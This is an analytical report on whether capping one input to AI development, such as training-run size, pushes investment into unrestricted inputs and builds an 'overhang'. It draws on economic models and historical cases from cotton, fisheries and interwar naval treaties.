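# Does restricting one input to AI development shift investment into latent capacity?

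## The question and the terms it needs

Most proposals for slowing the development of artificial intelligence restrict only one of the inputs that developers need. A government might forbid training runs above a certain size while leaving companies free to buy chips, build data centres, hire researchers and improve their methods. Some critics argue that developers will keep putting money and effort into the unrestricted inputs, building up unused capacity that they could turn into much more capable systems soon after the limit ends. This worry came up in the 2023 debate over a pause and again with the 2026 proposals for pacing frontier development.

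In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes one way a pause in AI development could do harm. Hardware and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, creating a "massive compute and/or algorithm overhang". When the pause lifted, the next advances would be explosive and riskier than steady progress would have been. This version of the argument assumes only that the unrestricted inputs keep growing as they would have anyway. A stronger version holds that the restriction itself pushes extra investment into them. People often conflate the two, which causes a good deal of the confusion about pauses.

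### Inputs and how they combine

A frontier AI model is one near the limit of what current systems can do. Developers produce it in a training run, where thousands of specialised chips process data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale yet attempted. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers also use compute (computing power) for experiments, which are smaller runs that show which changes in method are worth trying at full scale. Much of the same hardware can do all three, so a company may be able to move chips from running its chatbot to training its next model.

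Algorithms enter as a multiplier. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that lowers the compute needed for a given capability, and effective compute puts the two together:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a firm doubles its chips while its methods become one and a half times as efficient, its effective compute triples. The two factors in the formula aren't quite independent. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, so compute helps to produce efficiency. The AI forecasting research group AI Impacts also notes in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) that some improvements become available, or worthwhile, only at larger scale.

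The remaining inputs are data, electricity and skilled staff. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is low between researchers and chips, extra researchers do little for a firm that is short of chips.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, separates improvements in software from improvements in chip technology and chip production. A rule that restricts only training runs leaves all three open, so designers can still make better chips, manufacturers can make more of them, and programmers can get more out of each one.

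### Four kinds of limit

Most proposals target compute because it is the easiest input to see. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, explains in a 2026 essay on restraining AI capabilities that the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, and that large data centres need a great deal of power and infrastructure. He also warns that compute is only one input, and that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor. Which inputs remain unrestricted depends on the kind of limit.

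A cap on the size of a training run is the central case in the debate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check that no data centre takes part in a run above an agreed amount of total compute. Scher and Thiergart treat that amount as a stand-in for danger because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a more direct rule. Under such a cap, a company may still double its chips every year and use them to run inference, sell access to its models and experiment below the threshold. Developers could also use these unrestricted chips to cheat, by spreading a forbidden run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

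Regulators can also control how owners use their compute, for example by permitting inference and forbidding training. One of the methods that Scher and Thiergart favour restricts the links between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything outside. The slow connection could carry a model's text in and out, but it would be far too slow for the gradients, the numerical corrections that chips must exchange constantly when many of them train one model together. The owner can still buy as many such groups as it likes. They amount to more latent capacity if the restriction can be removed by changing a few cables than if it is built into a sealed chip design.

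A ceiling on the total stock of chips would prevent the build-up of hardware that a cap on training runs still allows. Governments could impose such a ceiling through the supply chain or by dismantling existing data centres. It would leave algorithms, data and staff unrestricted. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book Bostrom criticises, call for a broader global ban that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

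Export controls limit one country's access to chips without forbidding anyone to train AI models. The restricted country may respond by using its existing hardware as intensively as it can, stockpiling chips before the next rule, smuggling them, or building its own chip industry. Some strategists want such controls more for reasons of power than of safety. Carlsmith cites the 2024 proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a coalition of democracies to block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

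### Latent capacity and why it grows

Latent capacity consists of existing inputs that their owners are not using for frontier development but could use for it later. These inputs may be in use for other work. For example, a data centre that answers chatbot queries throughout a training pause is latent capacity if its owner could switch it to training afterwards. Chips in a warehouse with no electricity supply hardly count until someone connects them to power.

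Accumulation is growth in this stock that would have happened without the limit. For example, a firm receives chips that it had already ordered and that the limit didn't block. Displacement is extra investment that the limit causes in the unrestricted inputs. For example, a firm barred from a large training run spends the money on more chips or a bigger algorithms team than it would otherwise have had. Displacement always has to be inferred, because it is defined by comparison with a world without the limit, which we can't observe. Chip counts alone therefore can't distinguish it from accumulation.

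Two further kinds of behaviour complicate the count. Anticipatory stockpiling means buying an input early because a restriction on it is coming. It can add to the total or only bring forward purchases the buyer would have made later. Deliberate readiness means spending to keep the ability to resume. A laboratory might hold its training team together through a pause, rehearse on small runs and keep the code for the next large run up to date. Such spending need not enlarge the stock, but it shortens the activation time, which is how long the owner needs to turn latent capacity into working capability once the restriction is gone.

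### Where "overhang" comes from

The usual word for the danger is "overhang", which is older than any proposal for a pause. It grew out of a worry that software would arrive late. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what follows if programming rather than hardware limits AI. ("Singularity" here means a runaway improvement of machine intelligence.) Sandberg summarized the argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). An early singularity is likely to be slower and more predictable than a late one, because the longer the software takes, the more cheap hardware will be available to run it. Anna Salamon (2011) likewise argued that by the time somebody designs the software, there may be enough hardware to run AIs far faster than human thought.

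Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used the term "computing overhang" in a 2012 book chapter, which is cited in the *Computing Overhang* entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared. Bostrom used "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) when discussing how abruptly machine intelligence might take off. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* page uses the term in this older sense, for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software for the first one appears, so that one system probably becomes a large number almost at once.

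The older sense refers to the large gap between the computing power needed to train a model and the computing power needed to run it. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang* guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors and that about eight are enough to run it. The same reader estimates that a model three times as large takes nine times as much computing power to train but only three times as much to run, so the gap widens as models grow.

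In the debate over pauses, "overhang" came to mean how much the leading laboratories could quickly enlarge their biggest training run if allowed. Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several different answers. He recommended that people define the term every time or drop it. That seems right, so this report uses a broad definition, in which an overhang is a gap between the capability that existing inputs could produce and the capability that developers have produced so far. The AI Futures Project and Forethought use the narrower term "dry tinder" for the compute and software that build up under an agreement and could speed AI development if the agreement collapsed.

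An overhang can be in hardware, algorithms or data. There is a hardware overhang when developers own more chips than their largest training run has used, and an algorithmic overhang when researchers have found better methods that nobody has yet applied at full scale. A data overhang is material that no model has trained on. It can grow quickly when a limit stops training but allows deployment, because deployment produces records of chatbot use, which AI Impacts counts among the data that help build the next system.

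### A firm with 100 units of compute

An example with invented numbers distinguishes these ideas. A firm owns 100 units of compute and would own 200 a year later without intervention. It can use all its compute in a single training run, and its largest run so far used all 100 units. The government now bans frontier training for a year but does not restrict chip purchases.

| What happens during the pause | Stock after a year | Displacement (stock minus 200) | Largest possible run compared with the largest so far |
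|---|---|---|---|
| The firm buys what it would have bought anyway | 200 | 0 | 2.0 times |
| The firm moves extra money into chips | 240 | +40 | 2.4 times |
| The pause discourages investment | 150 | −50 | 1.5 times |

Every row has an overhang. In the first row, the pause displaces no investment, yet the firm can double its largest run as soon as the pause ends. In the last row, the pause has cut the firm's hardware by 50 units, yet an inspector would still find 50% more compute than any run had used. An overhang therefore doesn't prove displacement, and it can exist even when the pause has reduced the firm's hardware. Proving displacement requires comparing the firm's hardware with the 200 units it would have had without the pause, a figure nobody can observe once the pause has begun. If the firm would actually have bought 260 units, then 240 is a shortfall of 20.

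The rows also differ in what the firm can do next. With 200 units, it has as much hardware as it would have had without a pause. Any problem would come from reaching that level all at once, without the experience it would have gained on the way. It needs the 240 units to go beyond that level. Accumulation can therefore make progress more sudden, but only displacement can give the firm more hardware than it would have had without a pause.

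Accounting for algorithmic progress can reverse this result. Suppose that in a year without a pause the firm's methods would have become 1.5 times as efficient, giving it 200 × 1.5 = 300 units of effective compute. Suppose also that the pause slows this to 1.2 times. Carlsmith expects some slowdown if a pause much reduces work on AI capabilities and the compute available for experiments. The firm with 240 units then has 240 × 1.2 = 288 units of effective compute, fewer than it would have had without the pause, even though it has moved money into chips as in the displacement story.

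Stockpiling causes a different error. Suppose the firm hears of the pause in advance and buys 30 of its 100 new units before the pause starts. It enters the pause with 130 units, buys 70 more and ends with 200. Its total investment over the whole period is unchanged, but 30 of the purchases happen earlier. An observer who looks only at purchases during the pause will conclude that the limit reduced investment by 30 units, and one who looks only at the months before will conclude that it raised investment by 30.

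### The argument in five premises

The claim that a limit backfires through latent capacity needs all of the following:

1. The actors still want the capability, and they keep their budgets.
2. The limit leaves usable inputs free.
3. Investment in those inputs rises, or at least does not fall.
4. The limit ends, or somebody breaks it, while the stock still exists.
5. The stock turns into capability so fast that the outcome is worse than it would have been with no limit.

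The first is open to question because AI progress helps fund further AI progress. AI Impacts lists several such feedback loops: better systems earn revenue that pays for larger ones, the promise of further gains draws in investors, and work at the frontier attracts researchers who might otherwise leave. A pause weakens all of these. Frightening capabilities can also create a loop that slows progress, by turning the public and governments against further development, but AI Impacts judges that on balance the loops speed progress up. If so, a paused firm should expect to have less money than an unpaused one.

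The second premise depends mainly on how the limit is designed. "Usable" matters here as much as "free". A rule that fixes the stock of chips leaves a firm free to hire researchers, but if researchers can hardly substitute for chips, hiring them builds little latent capacity.

The third covers two claims. The weaker one, accumulation, is that investment does not fall, and Bostrom's warning requires only this. The stronger one, displacement, is that investment rises because of the limit. AI Impacts is sceptical about displacement into algorithms and offers three guesses as to why. Staff who enlarge training runs may not be the people who invent better methods, though AI Impacts finds this kind of shift "kind of plausible". Laboratories don't seem short of money for algorithmic work. And a laboratory that could have made much faster algorithmic progress would probably have done so already.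 The same article allows for a slower route, in which a blocked laboratory first works on products and turns to algorithms once the easy product gains run out. These are one writer's hunches from 2023, but they identify the right thing to measure, which is whether effort moves when a constraint starts to limit a laboratory.

The fourth premise matters because the size of the stock is irrelevant if a limit holds and nobody can evade it. AI Impacts considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable. A law can expire, a court can strike it down, or a government can repeal it out of alarm at a foreign rival's progress. Relaxing the limit gradually would release the same stock in smaller steps.

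The fifth premise depends partly on the speed of conversion. In one simplified model, there is an underlying curve of progress, and a laboratory jumps back to it as soon as the pause ends. In another, progress resumes at its old rate, and a one-year pause leaves the laboratory a year behind permanently. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere between the two and does not claim to know where. Even a full and instant catch-up would not establish the premise, because the comparison is with the outcome under no limit. We would still need to know whether two quiet years followed by a jump are better or worse than the same progress spread over two years. The quiet years may produce safety research, but they may also leave society with no practice in living alongside weaker systems, which is the harm Carlsmith associates with overhangs.

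If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be about 17 per cent. But they aren't independent. As total compute grows, inspectors find it harder to monitor runs above a fixed threshold, so a large build-up under the third premise makes the evasion in the fourth more likely. Regulators could try to defeat the second premise by covering more inputs, but Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody is doing secret algorithmic research would take far more alarming surveillance than anything compute rules require. Governments may not tolerate such a regime for long.

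## When limiting one input raises spending on another

A cap on one input has two opposing effects on spending on the others. The project's owner may use more of the uncapped inputs to make up for the capped one, which economists call the substitution effect. But the cap also makes the project less productive, and so less worth paying for, which is a reason to buy less of every input, including the unrestricted ones. This is the scale effect. Displacement, the stronger form of the third premise, happens only when the substitution effect is larger.

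Higher energy prices can either raise or lower manufacturers' demand for capital, as Hunt and Emerson point out in *Elasticities of Substitution in Regional Production Functions*. If firms can replace energy with capital, for example by buying machines that waste less heat, demand for capital rises. But if running more machines takes more energy, demand for both falls. A cap on training runs could also raise or lower demand for chips, since extra chips let a laboratory do more below the cap, but large runs are a main reason for buying chips.

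### Which effect wins

Take a project that combines a capped input, C, with a free input, F. Economists often model this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. With equal weights on the two inputs, output is

Y = (½C^ρ + ½F^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

(When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of C × F.) We also need to know what output is worth. Suppose an extra unit is worth less the more there is already, so that its price is

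P = Y^(−1/ε)

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. A low ε means buyers will pay much more rather than go without.

A small addition to F raises output by ½(Y/F)^(1/σ) per unit added. Multiplying this by the price gives what the addition is worth:

value of a little more F = ½ × F^(−1/σ) × Y^(1/σ − 1/ε)

A cap on C lowers output, Y. Because the owner hasn't yet changed F, the cap affects the value of F only through the last term. If the exponent on Y is negative, the fall in Y makes F more valuable and the owner buys more of it, whereas a positive exponent leads the owner to buy less. The exponent is negative only when the elasticity of substitution, σ, exceeds the price elasticity of demand for the output, ε, so a cap on one input raises the value of the other only in that case.

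Suppose a project starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. A regulator then halves C, while the price of F stays the same. The table shows how many units of F the owner wants afterwards.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output must stay at 1 (ε near 0) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.40 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
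| 0.5 | no amount is enough | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Any entry above 1 is displacement. In the column where output must stay at 1, an elasticity of substitution of 2 requires ½√0.5 + ½√F = 1, so F is about 1.67 units. At an elasticity of 1, the owner needs 2 units, because halving one input requires doubling the other. At 0.5, the formula for output becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 1/(2F)), which approaches 1 as F grows but never reaches it.

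An actor in a race may behave as if it were in that column. A government that believes it must match a rival's AI system at any price acts as though ε were close to zero, and so does a laboratory that expects the winner to take the whole market. These actors spend more on F when it is a poor substitute, up to the point where no amount of spending works, whereas an ordinary business spends less. The bottom left cell is a problem for anyone designing a limit, because a racer there can't buy its way around the cap and has to either give up or break the rule to get more of the capped input. A low elasticity of substitution therefore weakens the second premise of the backfire argument but may strengthen the fourth.

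Displacement also depends on which laboratories are capped. If only one is, its customers can switch to a rival, so demand for its output is very elastic. The laboratory will probably shrink, and its rivals will do the extra buying. If the same cap covers every laboratory, customers can't switch to an uncapped rival, so ε is lower and displacement is more likely. The displacement objection is therefore stronger against a universal limit than against one laboratory's decision to hold back, at least with respect to that laboratory's own spending.

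The table assumes that the owner can buy as much F as it likes at a steady price, which is doubtful for experienced AI researchers. If every laboratory wants the same few people, most of the extra money will go into their salaries, and total spending will rise without adding much latent capacity. Which row of the table applies to AI is also uncertain, because some existing estimates of σ for compute and AI researchers are above 1 and others are below it.

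### Invention and the expected length of a limit

The example held technology fixed. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that when an input becomes more expensive relative to others, this also encourages people to invent methods that use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. If it applies to AI, a shortage of compute should encourage researchers to look for algorithms that need less compute.

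Daron Acemoglu developed the idea into a formal model in 2002. Firms in the model pay a fixed cost to design a machine that works with one particular input, and sell copies of it. Hanlon (2014) explains in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* that two forces determine which designs are worth that cost. An abundant input offers a bigger market for machines that use it, but goods made from a scarce input sell at higher prices, which makes machines for the scarce input more profitable. Invention favours the abundant input when σ is above 1, because the market-size force is then stronger, and the scarce input when σ is below 1. If σ is above 2, invention favours the abundant input so strongly that its relative price ends up higher than before it became abundant.

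Under a limit on compute, invention in either direction could produce algorithmic progress, by making researchers and data more productive or by getting more out of each unit of compute. But the model covers only the direction of invention, not the amount. A laboratory could devote all its research to saving compute and still discover less than it would have without the limit, because it has less money or fewer chips for experiments.

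Designing a substitute requires an upfront payment, so it makes sense only if the shortage lasts long enough to earn the money back. Holding idle capacity becomes less worthwhile the longer the limit lasts, because the owner gains only if it ends. Suppose a unit of idle capacity would be worth 100 if the limit ended today, loses 30 per cent of its remaining value each year, and costs 10 a year to keep. Ignoring interest, an owner who expects a one-year pause will spend 10 to keep capacity that will be worth 70. Over three years, the owner spends 30 to keep capacity worth 34, which is barely worthwhile. Over four years, the cost is 40 and the capacity is worth 24. Under a permanent ban, the capacity is worth nothing unless the owner can put it to some permitted use.

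The incentive to keep capacity ready depends as much on how likely the limit is to end as on when it would end. If the limit has only a one-in-ten chance of ending after a year and otherwise stays for good, the expected value of keeping the capacity is 7 and the cost is 10. Owners therefore have the most reason to keep capacity ready during a pause with a published end date, and a reason to sell if everyone expects a ban to last. The longer the limit is expected to last, the more sense it makes to invest in ways of working within it.

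Keeping old capacity is a different decision from buying more. A firm that can get chips within a month of ordering has little reason to buy them a year before it can use them, particularly if better chips are on the way. But long delivery times, or fear that everyone will order at once when the limit ends, can make early buying sensible.

### British cotton in the American Civil War

The British cotton industry of the 1860s is the best-measured case of a shortage redirecting invention. In 1860 British mills got 77 per cent of their imported raw cotton from the United States and 17 per cent from India. The Union navy began blockading Southern ports in 1861, and American supplies fell sharply as the blockade tightened. India was the only large alternative, but its cotton arrived full of dirt, with small seeds that clung tightly to the fibre. The saw gins that Americans used to remove seeds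 tended to cut up the Indian fibres, so mills needed different machinery to use Indian cotton well.

Hanlon used British patents from 1855 to 1876 to see how inventors responded. He identified three types of machine that dealt with the main problems of Indian cotton: gins, machines for opening and beating the fibre, and carding devices that remove dirt. He compared them with 19 other types of preparing and spinning technology. During the war, patents for the three types roughly tripled relative to the others. Their share of the patents was about 4 to 6 per cent before the war, rose to over 15 per cent, with a peak in 1863, and was back to 6 per cent by 1867.

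With only three types in the affected group, the result could be due to chance. To check, Hanlon repeated the comparison for all 1,540 possible sets of three types and found practically none with as large an increase. The result is still just significant at the usual 5 per cent level under a much more conservative test. The number of patents that their owners thought valuable enough to renew after three years also rose, although that increase is not significant under the conservative test.

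Manufacturers turned the patents into machines quickly. Dobson & Barlow, a large maker of textile machinery, produced no gins before the war and then went through four designs in four years. Its customers also ordered alterations to at least 1,085 existing carding machines. Hanlon estimates that the mills wasted about 22 per cent of the Indian cotton they used in 1862, and between 15.5 and 17.9 per cent by 1866–68. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton also began to recover in October 1862, even though far more Indian cotton was on the market. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had become relatively abundant too, but inventors did little for those small suppliers, and the relative prices of their cotton stayed low. This makes it harder to explain the Indian recovery by a general wartime change in the market.

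The scale effect was also large in this episode. British cotton output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut. Patents for weaving and finishing machines, which are used later in the process, did not rise. So the shortage drew invention to one bottleneck while the industry as a whole shrank. It is unclear whether total investment rose or fell. Hanlon quotes the historian D. A. Farnie, who describes an extensive re-equipment of the mills, but we can't tell from output and patent counts how that compares with the investment the slump prevented.

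People in the trade expected the shortage to last. Many doubted that the South could keep up its production without slavery, and in August 1862 *The Economist* expected Southern cotton to be scarcer and more expensive for some time, "perhaps for ever". An inventor could therefore reasonably expect customers for Indian-cotton machinery after the war. This makes the case poor evidence about the effects of a pause that everyone expects to end in six months.

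Hanlon accepts that manufacturers may have improved their machines through practice in making them, rather than because inventors calculated where the profits were. Such learning by doing would matter less to the argument about AI than to economic theory, since methods improve either way. A bigger problem for the argument about AI is that the two kinds of cotton were close substitutes. An earlier estimate put the elasticity of substitution between them at 1.96, and Hanlon's own imprecise figures are above 5.5. If researchers and compute are much worse substitutes for each other, a compute limit could have a weaker effect on total effort. British mills were also free to make as much yarn as they could, whereas a government limiting AI training wants less of the output and might extend the limit to cover a workaround.

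### Salmon licences in British Columbia

Fishing is closer to the AI case in that respect, because regulators were trying to limit the industry's capacity to catch fish. Fish in the sea belong to nobody until a boat catches them, so each owner has a strong incentive to get a faster or bigger boat, even when the fleet already has far more capacity than it needs.

An early limit on fishing-boat licences in British Columbia encouraged the investment it was meant to restrain. In 1889 Canada's federal government allowed 500 licences on the Fraser River and gave 350 of them to canneries, in proportion to their canning capacity. Canneries had to expand to get more boats, so they did. New ones also opened, raising the total from 12 to 18 within three years. The government abandoned the limit in 1892, and by 1893 there were more than a thousand licences.

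In 1969 the government tried again and froze the number of licensed salmon boats. Owners began combining the licences of several small boats to build one large boat. Officials responded by restricting the length and tonnage of replacement boats, and later banned combining licences. Owners kept investing in better boats and equipment, because the rules did not cover things like engines, electronics or powered gear. The number of boats landing salmon fell from 6,104 in 1969 to 4,707 in 1980, but over roughly the same period the fleet's fishing capacity doubled, or perhaps trebled.

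Some of this was surely displacement, but the value of salmon also rose a great deal in the 1970s. Even without the licence limit, owners would have spent some of the extra money on fishing power, perhaps on more boats rather than better ones. The doubling therefore shows that the licences failed to control capacity, but not that capacity was higher than it would have been without them.

Dupont (1990), in *Input Controls in a Fishery*, tried to measure how the fishermen substituted other inputs for tonnage. She used a survey of boats from 1982, when the government was already restricting each boat's tonnage, to estimate how a change in permitted tonnage would alter the owner's most profitable use of labour, fuel and gear. Her method lets the boat's output change along with its mix of inputs, so it captures the substitution and scale effects together.

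The effect of limiting tonnage depended on the kind of boat. For seine boats, which encircle fish with a net, her estimates imply that a 10 per cent cut in tonnage leads to about 4 per cent more gear and 3 per cent less fuel, with almost no change in labour. For boats that use both gillnets and trolling lines, the same cut reduces labour by about 5 per cent and fuel by about 6 per cent. Gear on these boats also falls, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The limit therefore discouraged the use of unrestricted inputs on these boats, as the scale effect would predict. Boats that only trolled responded much like the seine boats, and boats that only used gillnets responded like the mixed ones.

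These estimates come from a single year and a sample with only 21 seine boats, and the estimate for those boats' gear is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Still, the results suggest that a single rule can raise one firm's spending on unrestricted inputs and lower another's, so the average firm may be a poor guide to the overall outcome. The two types of boat that could best get around the tonnage limit landed 62 per cent of the catch, and Dupont therefore concludes that the limit did not protect the fishery's profits on any large scale. If the AI developers best able to substitute for compute are also the largest, a limit on compute could fail in the same way even if most firms cut their spending on unrestricted inputs.

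Dupont's seine boats are one example of a wider pattern. Boyce (2004) refers to "considerable evidence" that restricting one input to fishing leads owners to substitute others. *Public Regulation and Production Factor Misallocation* studies Norwegian fish farms with government limits on pen volume and reports that they used their variable inputs more intensively. Substitution was only one source of lost profit in British Columbia, though. In *Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries*, Dupont also lists too many boats and the wrong mix of boats, and questions why policy had concentrated on substitution.

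Fisheries managers have a concept similar to latent capacity called "latent effort", which is fishing that existing permits would allow but nobody is currently doing. In British Columbia, latent effort was easy to maintain because the owner of an ordinary salmon licence could renew it every year by landing at least one fish every two years. In some of the province's other fisheries, including crab and hake, so many more boats were eligible than were fishing that the licences hardly restricted anyone. Managers who looked only at active boats would have missed the others that could legally start fishing after a good season or a rise in prices.

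### The Alaska halibut race

Alaska's halibut managers limited the total catch but not the number of boats, and closed the season when the fleet reached the limit. The season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 in 1980. Hartley and Fina report in *Changes in Fleet Capacity Following the Introduction of Individual Vessel Quotas* that by the mid-1990s it was down to 24-hour openings in many areas. The number of boat owners taking part rose from 3,472 in 1984 to 4,206 in 1990. More boats led to shorter seasons, which gave each owner another reason to catch fish faster.

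The figures don't establish that the short seasons caused the fleet to grow. The halibut catch was about 50 per cent larger in 1990 than in 1984, so the prospect of more fish could explain the extra boats. Entry was also easy, because almost any boat could carry the cheap fishing lines and managers timed the openings to avoid clashes with other fisheries.

The evidence for anticipatory stockpiling is better. Hartley and Fina say that the prospect of a limit on entry influenced many of the newcomers to the fishery, who believed that a record of taking part would secure them a place later. They were stockpiling claims to fish under the coming rules. The fishery council tried to stop this by deciding that fishing after 1990 would not count towards anyone's initial share. A government that plans to divide a compute allowance according to past use would give laboratories a similar reason to increase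 their use beforehand.

In 1995 the managers replaced the race with individual quotas. Each holder received a share of the permitted catch, which they could sell or take at any time in a season of about eight months. The quotas gave owners much less reason to pay for speed. In 1999, 1,613 boats landed halibut, 62 per cent fewer than in 1990. *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* reports that the fleet shrank from 2,057 boats to 1,090 by 2010. Its starting figure is about half the 1990 fleet, which suggests that part of the fall came before the quotas or that the two counts cover different boats. In both counts, fishing capacity fell under a restriction on catches once owners no longer had to compete for the same fish.

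Even the overcrowded fleet of the 1980s stayed in use between halibut openings. About 70 per cent of the owners also landed other species, and halibut brought in less than a quarter of their fishing revenue. A boat that also catches other species can cover its costs even if the halibut limit never ends, just as a data centre can by running chatbots during a training pause.

Quotas did not remove the spare capacity either. The 1,613 boats of 1999 averaged just under five trips each, and Hartley and Fina estimate that a boat working full time could have made 25. By that rough measure, the fleet was still up to five times larger than it needed to be. The boats also caught other species, and the council had restricted sales of quota to keep small owners in the business.

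## Naval treaties and the ships they left free

The model in the last section predicts the most displacement among rivals who feel they must match each other almost regardless of what it takes. The navies of the 1920s and 1930s fit that description better than fishing boats do. Their treaties also set limits in tons, so it is fairly easy to see which ships they covered and which they left free.

### What the treaties covered

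After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were all building or planning very large warships. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) mentions six American battle cruisers of the Lexington class and a Japanese programme of battleships and battle cruisers. (A battle cruiser has a battleship's guns but less armour, so that it can go faster.) Britain's Admiralty found that it could not afford to keep racing, but it also could not risk stopping while the others continued.

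On 6 February 1922 these three powers, together with France and Italy, signed a treaty in Washington. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships and, separately, of aircraft carriers. A capital ship was any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. In April 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, added tonnage limits for the smaller classes, which the United States, Britain and Japan had to meet by the end of 1936. The table combines the 1922 figures with the 1930 figures from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

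| Class (limits in tons) | Treaty | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Heavy cruisers (guns over 6.1 inches) | 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 1930 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
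| Submarines | 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

In 1922, France and Italy each accepted limits of 175,000 tons of capital ships and 60,000 tons of carriers, but in 1930 they did not accept limits on the total tonnage of smaller classes of ship.

The Washington negotiators clearly considered latent capacity. Each power had to disable most of its surplus capital ships within six months, through steps including the removal of guns and fire-control instruments, and finish scrapping them within eighteen. The treaty also barred peacetime preparations for converting merchant ships into warships, except for strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches.

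The treaty's limits still left large gaps. A country could build as many cruisers as it liked, provided each displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. Destroyers and submarines had no total limit either. A carrier of 10,000 tons or less did not count as a carrier, and the treaty set no limit on aircraft.

The London treaty closed the gap for small carriers and, for the three largest navies, the gaps for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also postponed almost all new battleships until 1937. But it still exempted auxiliaries that met certain conditions, such as supply ships and tenders that service submarines. An exempt ship could go no faster than 20 knots, operate no more than three aircraft at sea, and have no armour or landing deck. Both treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

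### The 10,000-ton cruisers

With battleships restricted, navies began building cruisers up to the new size limit. The article *Treaty Cruiser* describes the limit as an accidental minimum as well as a maximum, because no navy wanted its cruisers to be weaker than a rival's. The resulting race brought the powers back to negotiate in 1927, when they failed to agree, and again in 1930. Pen and Sword Books' page for John Jordan's history *Warships After Washington* also links the effective ban on new battleships to a greater emphasis on large cruisers.

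By 1930 the United States planned to complete fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935, with a total displacement of 150,000 tons. The London treaty allowed it up to eighteen, Britain fifteen and Japan twelve. The three countries' heavy cruiser allowances totaled 435,200 tons, about as much as twelve battleships of the largest permitted size.

It is less clear how many of these cruisers the treaty caused. The U.S. Naval Institute's article credits the Washington conference with creating the 10,000-ton, 8-inch type, but also reports that Britain, the United States and several smaller powers were already building lighter cruisers before the conference met. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, the British Hawkins class had already led other navies towards bigger guns. So navies would have built many new cruisers in the 1920s without the treaty, some of them large. The treaty probably made them larger and more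 alike, and perhaps more numerous, but a count of the ships built can't separate these effects.

### Battle cruisers finished as carriers

The Washington treaty itself permitted a second response. A new carrier could normally displace no more than 27,000 tons, but each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons within its total allowance and could use hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The treaty's stated reason was to save money. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, the treaty also limited these carriers' guns so that nobody could build a battleship with a flight deck and call it a carrier.

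The United States had a strong reason to use the exception. According to a U.S. Navy history page, existing ships had nearly filled the battleship allowance, while the carrier allowance was mostly empty. The navy therefore completed two of its six planned battle cruisers, Lexington and Saratoga, as carriers. At their treaty size of 33,000 tons each, they took up almost half of the carrier allowance.

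Japan chose the battle cruisers Akagi and Amagi to convert into aircraft carriers. An earthquake wrecked Amagi in 1923, and the navy replaced her with Kaga, an unfinished battleship. According to Haze Gray & Underway, a reference site on warships, the builders left both hulls largely unchanged but completely reworked everything from the main deck up. The extra short decks at the bow, meant to let aircraft take off straight from the hangar, were nearly useless, and Kaga was rather slow. The navy rebuilt Kaga in 1934–35 and Akagi between October 1935 and August 1938.

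These conversions shifted investment from one kind of ship to another without necessarily adding to it. The two navies had already paid for much of the steel and had to choose between finishing each hull as a carrier and breaking it up. Without the treaty, they would have spent even more to finish the hulls as battle cruisers. Compared with what the two navies would have had in 1930 without a treaty, the treaty certainly shifted investment into large carriers, but it probably didn't shift any into warships as a whole.

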